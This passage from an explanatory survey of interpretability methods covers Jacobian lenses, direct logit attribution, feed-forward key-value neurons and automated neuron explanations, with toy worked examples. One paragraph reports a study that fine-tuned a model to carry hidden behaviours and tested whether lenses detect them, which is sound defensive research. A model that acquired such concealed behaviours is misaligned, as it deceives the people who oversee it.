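The columns of V are the two lens vectors. Its pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the amount *c* of each vector in the state, and σ swaps the two amounts. In the toy model, the vector for "Paris" is (0, 1) and the one for "Rome" is (1, 0), so the state (0.2, 1.0) contains 1.0 of Paris and 0.2 of Rome. After the swap, the state is (1.0, 0.2), the last layer turns it into (0.2, 1.0), and the model answers "Rome". In a real model, the swap leaves the rest of the state vector unchanged.

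In the main experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it in one word. If the model chose soccer, they might swap the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every position. The target, in this case "Rugby", was always outside the model's ten most likely answers before the swap. After the swap, the target reached the top five in 88 per cent of trials.

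A high success rate is partly due to the definition of lens vectors, which are directions that raise the logits of their tokens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether other directions for the same concept would work as well. To find a concept's direction without using the lens, they recorded the model's state before it answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the mean state for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into its best approximation as a sum of 16 lens vectors with non-negative weights, and the remainder.

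The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance, but swapping along this part brought the target into the top five in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when swapping along the remainder. When the researchers also held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, the effect of the remainder fell to zero. So the remainder's small effect came from later layers turning it back into a lens direction.

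The researchers rescaled both parts to the same length, so these figures compare changes of equal size. A lens part with 6.5 per cent of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the rescaling strengthens it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment shows that lens directions are much more effective for their length, but not that the lens part would have a larger effect than the remainder at their natural sizes.

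Changing a report is also easier than changing the result of a calculation. *J-Space* describes a test of the harder task, in which the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6, although neither number was part of the swap, so the later layers must have used the altered animal to look up the number of legs. A larger test included swaps such as France for China in questions about capitals and languages. The model gave the answer that fitted the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Gurnee and colleagues report that most failures occurred when the lens vector for the original concept was already weak before the swap, which suggests that the model often stores a concept in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

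### Concepts the lens can't name

The J-lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it has no single entry for a concept that needs several tokens. It shows "prompt injection" as two separate entries and "blackmail" as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to address this with a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word would appear, and averaged the model's states at the last position. They then subtracted the average over all the words and rescaled the result so that directions in which states vary a lot anyway count for less. The template lens does decode "blackmail", but it resembles the tuned lens in some ways, and Gurnee and colleagues say it shares some of the same problems.

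A list of tokens also can't show how concepts relate to each other. A reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" would look the same whether the model had represented that spiders have eight legs or had only activated three related ideas. Some readings make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or content that people fail to recognise.

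Most J-lens readings in roughly the first third of the layers are noise. Early layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or the lens may fail there because the final layer is so far away.

### A different backward pass for early layers

Blank and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. Each backward pass multiplies the derivatives of many layers, so errors from the linear approximation can build up by the time the pass reaches the early layers. The R-lens replaces some of these derivatives with the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, the input-attribution method that divides the output among the inputs. It treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant and splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors.

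The R-lens also changes the rule for activation functions. SiLU, which many recent models use, multiplies its input z by a factor between 0 and 1. At z = −3 the factor is 0.047 and the output is −0.14. The true derivative there is −0.088, because the function rises slightly as z becomes more negative. The R-lens treats the factor as a constant, so it uses 0.047 as the derivative, which has the opposite sign. The resulting matrix no longer gives the average first-order effect of a change, so the method has to be justified by its results.

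Those results favour the R-lens on all but the smallest models. Blank and colleagues measured how often the intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. The R-lens's gain over the J-lens grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Because that model mixes several parallel residual streams, they also had to freeze the mixing weights. In their examples, the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranks it below 1,000th.

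Blank and colleagues conclude that early layers do contain content that a lens can express in words. "Italy" at the word "Verona" could still be a by-product that no later layer needs, so the causal test matters more. They removed the directions for intermediate concepts on 30 two-step questions and sampled eight answers to each question. Removing R-lens directions from the first half of the layers lowered accuracy more than removing J-lens or logit-lens directions, except on the two smaller mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their feed-forward parameters for each token. This is fair evidence that the J-lens misses usable content in early layers, though it comes from only 30 questions of one type.

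### What survives the averaging

Suppose that in the toy model the last layer swaps the coordinates on half of all prompts and leaves them alone on the other half. The average of the two Jacobians is

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The average matrix turns (0.2, 1.0) into (0.6, 0.6), so "Paris", "Rome" and "the" each get 33 per cent. The lens is now wrong on every prompt, because the average matrix describes neither kind of prompt.

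Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. In four open models, they found that the averaged Jacobian stretches and shrinks vectors quite differently from the individual Jacobians behind it. They then worked out which directions the average preserves. For a direction *v* of length 1,

$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

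Here *a* is the average size of the effect that a small push along *v* has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect points in the same direction at successive later positions, as it might for the topic of a document, and low if its direction changes from word to word, as it might for parts of speech. The factor $\rho_c$ is high if the effect is the same in different contexts.

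In the example with two kinds of prompt, a push along (1, 1) has the same effect on both kinds, so $\rho_c$ = 1. A push along (1, −1), the direction that distinguishes Paris from Rome, has opposite effects on the two kinds, so $\rho_c$ = 0 and the lens loses that direction completely.

This result offers a simpler explanation for a finding that Gurnee and colleagues connect with a workspace of limited capacity: combinations of a few lens vectors never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's states. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction that survives the averaging can account for any share of the variance. The small share is therefore compatible with a workspace but is weak evidence for one.

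Yan and colleagues (2026) explain the lens differently in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of source and target positions. The large values were mostly where the source and target positions were the same, or in the rows and columns of a few particular positions. They treat the rest as noise and propose fitting the lens only on the pairs with the largest values.

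Ostrow and colleagues object to part of this analysis because it relies on a theorem for bell-shaped distributions, while the states of language models contain extreme outliers. But their own formulas start one position after the source, so they omit the same-position effects that Yan and colleagues found to be large. Gurnee and colleagues had tried fitting the lens on the same position alone and on later positions alone, and say their overall findings held up under such changes. Neither account explains why the choice of positions matters so little.

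Two lenses that differ only in their fitting corpus can also show different tokens for the same state, according to *Sparse Readout Prism*. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from restricting the corpus, but individual readings can change even when average scores stay the same. A user who relies on a single reading should therefore check it with a second lens or a swap.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey developed the J++-lens to reduce the damage from averaging. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each cluster, using relevance-propagation rules for the backward pass. It then takes a weighted sum of the eight matrices, with the weights fitted on questions that have a known intermediate step. For example, a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood has "heart" as its intermediate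 step. Clusters with incoherent readings get small or negative weights.

The result is again a single matrix per layer, so the J++-lens can't use one matrix for prompts that swap coordinates and another for prompts that don't. Unlike the J-lens, it also needs labelled questions. Tests on hidden intermediate steps will somewhat overstate its performance because its weights were trained on that task, although eight weights per layer are too few to memorise many answers.

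Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens (J-lens) on a different task. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-4B to behave in hidden ways, such as bringing up a certain topic, and used each lens to translate the directions in which the weights had changed most into tokens. Across 12 settings, the J-lens usually ranked a word for the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did when they looked at single layers. It rarely did better when they combined all the layers, because it also favoured the same unrelated tokens in many of them. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and the J-lens in 11. Both lenses gave mixed results when used to translate differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations instead of their weights.

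## Which words does each component push up or down?

A lens decodes the whole residual stream at a given layer, so it can't show which attention head or feed-forward block contributed a word. Direct logit attribution instead applies W_U to the output of one component. The final vector is the sum of these outputs, so each logit can be split into one contribution per component. A single forward pass is enough to compute all the contributions.

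In the toy model of Paris and Rome, the shares are:

| Term | Vector | Share of "Paris" | Share of "Rome" | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle state | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Last layer | (0.8, −0.8) | 0.8 | −0.8 | +1.6 |
| Final vector | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.8 |

Direct logit attribution credits a word to the component that writes it into the stream, whatever caused the component to do so. Here, the last layer gets a positive share for "Paris" and the middle state gets a negative one. Those shares are a fair account if an attention head in the last layer had just brought in new information. If the layer instead swaps the two coordinates on every prompt, the middle state determined the answer despite its negative share.

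### The shared divisor

Logit shares add up exactly only if the final normalisation's divisor, σ, is held at its value for the prompt. With *r* for the final vector and *c* for one component's output, the approximate share and the exact direct effect are

$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{c}{\sigma}\,W_U \qquad\qquad \text{effect}(c) = \text{norm}(r)\,W_U - \text{norm}(r - c)\,W_U$$

ignoring the normalisation's fixed weights and offsets. Suppose that normalisation simply divides a vector by its length, that *r* is (3, 4), and that a component wrote the (3, 0) in it. The length is 5, so the component's share of the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 3/5 = 0.6. Without the component, the vector is (0, 4), which normalises to (0, 1). The difference falls from −0.2 to −1, so the exact effect is 0.8. The extra 0.2 comes from "Rome", whose logit rises from 0.8 to 1 because the divisor has shrunk.

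Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 texts. On average, the approximate share differed from the exact effect by 49 per cent of the typical effect's size (confidence interval 30 to 66 per cent). They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant divisor, which made the models' predictions slightly worse but reduced this error to zero.

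Baroni and colleagues measured only the logit of the correct token, so the error may be smaller for logit differences. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, gives a typical logit of −77.8 for the predicted token in GPT-2 small. If removing a head shrinks the divisor by 1 per cent, that logit drops to about −78.6, while a logit difference of 3.56 rises only to 3.60. Most of the change in the single logit is a shift that all tokens share.

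Some neurons act mainly through the divisor. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large output vectors but add about the same amount to every logit, so their share of any logit difference is close to zero. Replacing their activations with an average made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the version with a constant divisor. The neurons lengthen the final vector, which shrinks the differences between all the logits and makes the model less confident.

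### What an attention head writes

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its share of a logit splits further by source token. *Summing Up the Facts* gives the formula. For the token *t* and the source position *k*,

$$\text{share}_{k}(t) = \frac{\alpha_k\,\text{norm}(z_k)\,W_V W_O}{\sigma}\cdot w_t$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the attention weight, $z_k$ the stream at position $k$, $W_V W_O$ the fixed matrix that determines what the head carries over, and $w_t$ the column of $W_U$ for $t$. Suppose that at the end of the sentence about Mary and John, a head puts a weight of 0.6 on "Mary" and 0.2 on "John". With a weight of 1, the vector from "Mary" would add 3 to the logit difference, and the vector from "John" would subtract 1. If the other positions add nothing, the head contributes 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.6.

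*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses attention heads' contributions to the output to find the source of a model's errors. GPT-2 small can predict the third letter of an acronym, mostly through three attention heads. An automatic search for words that the model gets wrong found mainly acronyms with A or S as the third letter. Head 10 in layer 10, one of the three, was also the largest source of the wrong letters.

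### Keys and values

A feed-forward block offers a finer division, because its output is a sum over neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe each neuron as an entry in a memory. Its input weights are a key $k_i$, which responds to a pattern in the text, and its output vector is a value $v_i$, which the block adds to the stream in proportion to the response:

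$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

The neuron's push on a token *t* is $m_i\,(v_i \cdot w_t)$, apart from the final divisor. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so we can use it to rank the whole vocabulary without running a prompt. The activation $m_i$ scales the dot products on a given prompt. If a neuron's output vector has a dot product of 0.5 with "Paris" and −0.3 with "Rome", an activation of 2 adds 1.0 to the first logit and subtracts 0.6 from the second, before the final division.

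Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. One neuron in layer 13 responded to text that ends partway through a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7". Another in layer 6 responded to military texts that end in "base" or "bases". Some neurons promote a word that completes the pattern they respond to. A neuron in layer 15 promotes "part", which was the next word in 92 per cent of the 50 passages that activated it most, including one that breaks off after "owing in large". A neuron in layer 16 promotes "line" after phrases such as "one ship of the".

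Such neat pairs are rare. For each neuron, Geva and colleagues compared the value's top token with the word that followed the passage that most strongly activated the key. The two hardly ever matched in layers 1 to 10, and they matched for at most about 3.5 per cent of neurons in higher layers. Chance would give 0.0004 per cent, so the link is real, but a neuron's top token rarely predicts the next word. The lack of matches in the lower layers may be due to the same mismatch of coordinates that distorts the logit lens's results.

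Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for themes instead of exact next words. They drew ten output vectors at random from each layer of the Wikipedia model and of GPT-2 small, 280 in all, and gave graduate students the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each. A theme had to cover at least four of them. One vector in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another promotes "which", "whose", "whom" and "where". The table shows what share of the top tokens belonged to some theme:

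| What the students examined | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors with similar statistics | 22.7% | 16% |
| Outputs of whole feed-forward blocks | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The last row leaves out themes that consist of punctuation or very common words. The percentages count tokens, so 55.1 per cent is not the share of vectors that made sense. Vectors had 1.5 themes on average in the Wikipedia model and 1.1 in GPT-2, compared with about 0.5 for random vectors. The random vectors provide a baseline, which is needed because people evidently find themes in noise. In the Wikipedia model, though, all the themes in random vectors were names rather than shared meanings or grammatical forms.

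Geva and colleagues also tested whether the themes affect the text the model generates. They picked ten output vectors in GPT-2 whose top tokens were words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed those neurons' activations at a high value. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, though the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Banning a list of words reduced the share less, to 46.9 per cent.

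A later approach derives the themes from the predictions each component contributes to. Oskin trained a 12-layer model of the GPT-2 small design and calculated the shares of 46,080 components, each a single neuron or a single coordinate of an attention head, in 1.5 million predictions. Oskin then listed the tokens for which each component ranked among the 20 largest contributors. About 48 per cent of components ranked in the top 20 often enough, and for sufficiently related tokens, to get a description such as "first names" or "units of measurement". Nearly all feed-forward neurons in the last layer ranked there often enough to describe, but only 1 or 2 per cent did in the first layers.

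Evidence from newer models concerns the keys more than the values. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons in models such as Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 with features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn a set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Neurons scored almost as well as these features when used to recognise properties of a text, such as its sentiment (0.876 against 0.879 in Llama-3.1-8B). But neurons in an untrained Llama reached 0.837, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that the units are meaningful. The test also uses only activations, so it doesn't measure which words an output vector promotes.

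### Promoted and suppressed words

In many recent models, a neuron can push down the words that the projection of its output vector ranks highest. The feed-forward blocks in these models are gated, so a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the stream, and this product is often negative. A negative activation reverses the whole ranking. With an activation of −2 instead of 2, the example neuron subtracts 1.0 from "Paris" and adds 0.6 to "Rome".

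Oskin found that 48 per cent of the components behind a prediction had negative activations in Llama-3.2-1B and 47 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with none in GPT-2. Oskin then amplified single components and checked whether the logits moved as the output vector implied. Forecasts that ignored the activation's sign were right 52 per cent of the time for Llama and 57 per cent for Qwen, little better than chance, while those that included it were right 96 and 97 per cent of the time. For these models, a list of the words that a neuron "promotes" is therefore incomplete without the sign of its activation on the given prompt.

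A token can become the top prediction because components push it up or because they push other tokens down. In the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues examined the ten neurons with the largest outputs when a feed-forward block changed the top token. In a 24-layer GPT-2, these neurons gave an average push of 1.3 to tokens that had just moved into first place and stayed there, and the strongest single push averaged 8.5. They gave an average push of 0.1 to tokens that had just lost first place, so those tokens were mostly overtaken rather than pushed down. The last few layers are an exception, because some neurons there push strongly against the top token.

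Oskin reached a similar conclusion with pairs of passages that share their last four tokens but lead to different predictions. In six models, the token predicted in one passage still got roughly half to three quarters as much push in the other, where it lost. Removing the eight components that pushed hardest against it made it win in only 8 to 26 per cent of pairs, and Oskin reports that the same removal would have helped any other token as much. These results fit badly with work by McDougall and colleagues on attention heads that suppress a word the model is about to copy. Such heads may matter for particular kinds of text but be too uncommon to show up in averages.

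### Exact shares of probability

Shares of a logit don't translate into shares of a probability, because softmax is not linear. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, proposes a way to divide up the probability itself, by layer. It uses integrated gradients, the method that adds up gradients along a path, but the path runs through the model's own states, from a baseline to the first chosen layer, then to the next, and so on to the last. Each layer gets the part of the path that ends at its state. Let $f(h)$ be the probability that the logit lens gives the target token for state *h*. The integral along each stretch equals the difference between its endpoints, so

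$$IG_j = f(h_j) - f(h_{j-1}), \qquad \sum_j IG_j = f(h_{\text{final}}) - f(h_{\text{baseline}})$$

A layer's share is the change in the logit-lens probability since the previous chosen layer, and the software computes it without gradients. In the toy model, the baseline is the zero vector, which gives "Paris" a probability of 33 per cent. The middle state gives it 21 per cent and the final vector 47 per cent. The middle state's share is therefore −12 percentage points and the last layer's is +26, which add up to the total change of +14.

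The sum would be exact whatever the intermediate readings were. If the lens had wrongly given "Paris" 90 per cent at the middle state, the shares would be +57 and −43, which still add up to +14. IG-Lens therefore has all the logit lens's problems with shifted coordinates, because an exact sum rules out only arithmetic errors.

The shares also depend on the choice of layers and baseline. Nguyen asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the capital of Vietnam and calculated shares for layers 12 to 16 only. Layer 12 gets 0.96 of the probability of the word "capital" in the answer, but this includes everything that layers 1 to 11 did. Layer 16 gets 0.59 of the probability of the second half of "Hanoi". Nguyen acknowledges that the method ignores what a layer contributes through later blocks, and proposes testing whether a word's probability falls most when the layer where that probability appears is disabled.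 The paper contains no results from this test.

To split the probability further, among the heads and neurons of a layer, one would have to add their outputs one at a time, and each component's share would depend on its place in the order. Logit shares don't depend on the order as long as σ stays fixed, so they remain the more natural choice for single components.

### Words that a later component erases

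A component may write something into the stream that a later component removes. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small research model with four layers. To track how much of a component's output *b* is still present in a later state *a*, they used the projection ratio:

$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

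If a head writes (2, 0) and the stream is then (2, 3), the ratio is 4/4 = 1. If a later head adds (−1.8, 0), the stream becomes (0.2, 3) and the ratio drops to 0.1.

The ratio for the output of head 2 in the first layer stayed at about 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block write in the opposite direction to head 2's output and together remove about 91 per cent of it. Janiak and colleagues then subtracted head 2's output from the information these six heads carry over, while leaving it in the stream. The ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads remove the output because they read it from the stream.

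Janiak and colleagues then built prompts that exploit this. GELU-4L continues "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and direct logit attribution gives the first-layer head a large share of the preference for "bottom" over "top". That share hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts. The head pushes towards "bottom" whatever the text is about, and later heads cancel most of the push. Three other prompts, with "State", "Church" and a pair of underscores as the answers, gave the same result. Replacing the inputs of four other heads with large shares changed those shares sharply.

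The shares still sum correctly in such cases. If one head adds 1.5 to a logit difference and a second head reads the first's output and adds −1.4, their shares sum to 0.1. But it is a mistake to describe the first head as a reason for the answer and the second as a reason against it. Without the first head, the second would have nothing to erase, so the logit difference would change by only 0.1.

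Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push towards "bottom" cancels out. They also recommend combining direct logit attribution with activation patching. Averaging would miss an erased output that varies with the prompt in the same way as the answer does, but patching would reveal it because the erasing heads respond to the change.

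Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, but cancellation is common in larger ones. Oskin found that the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution across 18 models. Not all of this is erasure, since two components can push in opposite directions without either reading the other's output. Oskin regards most of it as upkeep of the residual stream that has little to do with the prediction, and proposes keeping the sign of each contribution and measuring components against the net total. With this method, 53 components accounted for 90 per cent of the total in Oskin's own GPT-2-sized model, compared with 23,971 when the signs were dropped.

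The count is small partly because of how it is defined. Suppose four components contribute 5, 3, −4 and −2, which sum to 2. The first alone exceeds 90 per cent of that sum, so the signed count is one, even though the result also depends on how far the other three cancel. With absolute values, the total is 14 and all four components are needed to reach 90 per cent.

Oskin therefore also removed the top-ranked components and ran the model again. Removing 128 of them changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 random ones changed at most 5 per cent, so the ranking finds components that matter. The sizes of the shares are less reliable. The predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 per cent of the sum of the removed shares, because the remaining components partly compensated. The shares also favour late layers. The later half of the model received about twice as much credit as the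 earlier half, but removing the later half's top 16 components changed 32 per cent of predictions, and removing the earlier half's top 16 changed 29 per cent.

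## What text makes a neuron fire, and does that show what the neuron does?

Vocabulary projection of a neuron's output vector shows which words the neuron promotes when it is active. To find out what makes it active, researchers run a large collection of text, called a corpus, through the model and record the neuron's activation at every token. They then collect the passages with the highest activations and try to name what those passages have in common. Researchers used such a list to identify the neuron that responds to unfinished ranges of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

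The procedure needs only forward passes, but it produces a lot of data. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so a corpus of a million tokens gives almost 37 billion activations. Software usually keeps a short list of the passages that activate each neuron most strongly and discards the rest.

Naming the pattern is harder than collecting the passages. Suppose a neuron activates most strongly on "1999", "2004" and "1987". "Years" is the obvious name, but the list could look the same for a neuron that responds to any four-digit number, or to any number after the word "in". Choosing between these names requires text that fits only one of them, such as "2004 chairs".

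### Grouping neurons that fire together

DistilGPT-2, a reduced version of GPT-2 small, has more than 18,000 neurons. According to the *NMF* page of the Ecco package's documentation, looking at them one by one isn't always helpful, because they fire rarely and many are redundant. *Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) therefore groups them by non-negative matrix factorisation. The activations form a table A with one row per neuron and one column per token. The software looks for two smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers and whose product is close to A.

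Take three neurons and the four tokens "she", "ran", "he" and "home":

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column of W puts the first two neurons in one group, with the second firing twice as strongly as the first. The first row of H gives that group's strength at each token, which is high at "she" and "he". The user reads two rows instead of three. With Ecco's default settings, the user would read ten rows instead of 18,000.

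Alammar applied this to a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. One of the ten groups of neurons in the lowest layer seemed to respond to pronouns. Others were active at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, which suggests that their neurons respond to position. The groups come from a single passage, though, so the pronoun group might respond to something else in another text. Alammar recommends using such pictures as a starting point for testable hypotheses.

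Ecco sets negative activations to zero before it groups the neurons. This loses little in GPT-2, where negative activations are always small, but it would discard a large part of the activity in newer models with gated feed-forward blocks. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) instead uses a variant called semi-nonnegative factorisation, which allows negative numbers in W but not in H. If two neurons have activations of 3 and −2 at one token and 6 and −4 at another, this method can put them in one group with strengths of 1 and 2 at the two tokens. Ecco would set the second neuron's activations to zero and leave it out of the group.

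### Descriptions written by another model

Nobody can read the top passages of every neuron in a large model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work at OpenAI with GPT-4. First, an "explainer" model receives passages with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the step. A model then simulates the neuron, predicting its activation at each token of a text from the explanation alone. The score is the correlation between the simulated activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

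$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. If the real activations at five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2 and the simulated ones are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the score is 60/√(48 × 80), or 0.97. The score is high even though the explanation failed to predict the weaker response, because the largest values affect the correlation most.

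OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's shorter announcement of the same title, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that more than 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on how the neurons responded to them. They also rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations.

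Later work kept the basic design. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions that Choi and colleagues had produced in 2024 for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, a model wrote 20 candidate descriptions, and a simulator fine-tuned for the task selected the one that best predicted the neuron's real activations. Choosing the best of 20 should give better descriptions than taking the first, but it doesn't correct for anything the simulator's test misses.

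### One unit, three meanings

A pattern in the top passages may belong to the corpus instead of the neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaningful units in BERT, an older model that turns sentences into vectors. The sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 in the last layer had a clear theme in each corpus, but never the same one:

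| Corpus | Sentences with the highest activation |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Historical events, with the date at the start |
| Novels | A character taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase |

The researchers then showed each set of ten sentences to two annotators, without revealing whether it contained top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for single units, compared with 14 per cent of the sets of randomly selected sentences. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, which combine all 768 units with arbitrary weights. A convincing theme therefore does not show that the unit itself is special. Across the four corpora in the study, each unit had 2.5 different themes on average.

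Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each corpus occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore often close together and share a topic. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Italy are mostly German-speaking, but north is not the direction of German, because the northernmost towns in France speak French.

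These units were coordinates of BERT's final vector, which correspond to coordinates of the residual stream rather than to feed-forward neurons. There was little reason to expect a single coordinate to have its own meaning, so the study is weaker evidence against meaningful feed-forward neurons than people often assume. Its advice to check a pattern on several corpora applies to both coordinates and neurons.

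### Checking an explanation for errors

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 explanations drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 top-scoring ones, which had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's own evaluation. For each explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the explanation.

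The neurons fired on 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted their explanations (precision). Of the phrases on which they fired, 50 per cent fitted the explanations (recall). One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, did not fire on "Thursday" but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, did not fire on "herself" but fired in a sentence about a doorknob.

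The test counts any activation above zero as firing, which makes it strict in one respect. A neuron that responds strongly to years and faintly to many other things would get a low recall, even if the faint responses hardly affect the model. This strictness doesn't explain the low precision, which means that many neurons did not respond at all to text that should have activated them.

How could these explanations have scored so well? Huang and colleagues point to the ten passages used for scoring, of which five contained the neuron's strongest activations and five were random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The second half is wrong, but the score reveals this only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance is

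$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

so the explanation will get a perfect score 99.5 per cent of the time. Among the 300 explanations, the score had almost no relation to accuracy in the new test (a correlation of −0.1).

Some explanations are also too vague to check. More than 30 per cent of the full set contain the phrase "related to". Another common form gives a general category followed by a narrower one, such as sentence-ending punctuation, "specifically periods", so it isn't clear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark.

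### Weak activations

The passages that activate a neuron most strongly show only the extreme end of its activity. Suppose a neuron fires 10,000 times in a million tokens. Its 200 strongest activations average 8 and are all on years. The other 9,800 average 0.5, and only a tenth of them are on years. The top 20 passages would all show the neuron firing on years, but years account for only 1,180 of the 10,000 activations, or about 12 per cent.

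The weak activations, which would never reach the list, account for three quarters of what the neuron adds to the stream over the whole corpus. A neuron adds its output vector in proportion to its activation, and here the strong activations add up to 200 × 8 = 1,600 and the weak ones to 9,800 × 0.5 = 4,900.

The remedy is to sample passages from every level of activation. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences of each corpus by a unit's activation, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of unit 275 increased. A steady rise or fall across five groups would occur by chance for 1.7 per cent of unit-word pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues found one for 23 to 30 per cent of pairs within each corpus.

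Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora, but that is far more than expected by chance, which would almost never produce the same trend four times. So some units do have a stable, though gradual, relation to certain words. Most trends in one corpus don't carry over to the others.

For gated models, the sample should also cover strong negative activations, which a list sorted from the highest value down leaves out.

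### Several meanings in one neuron

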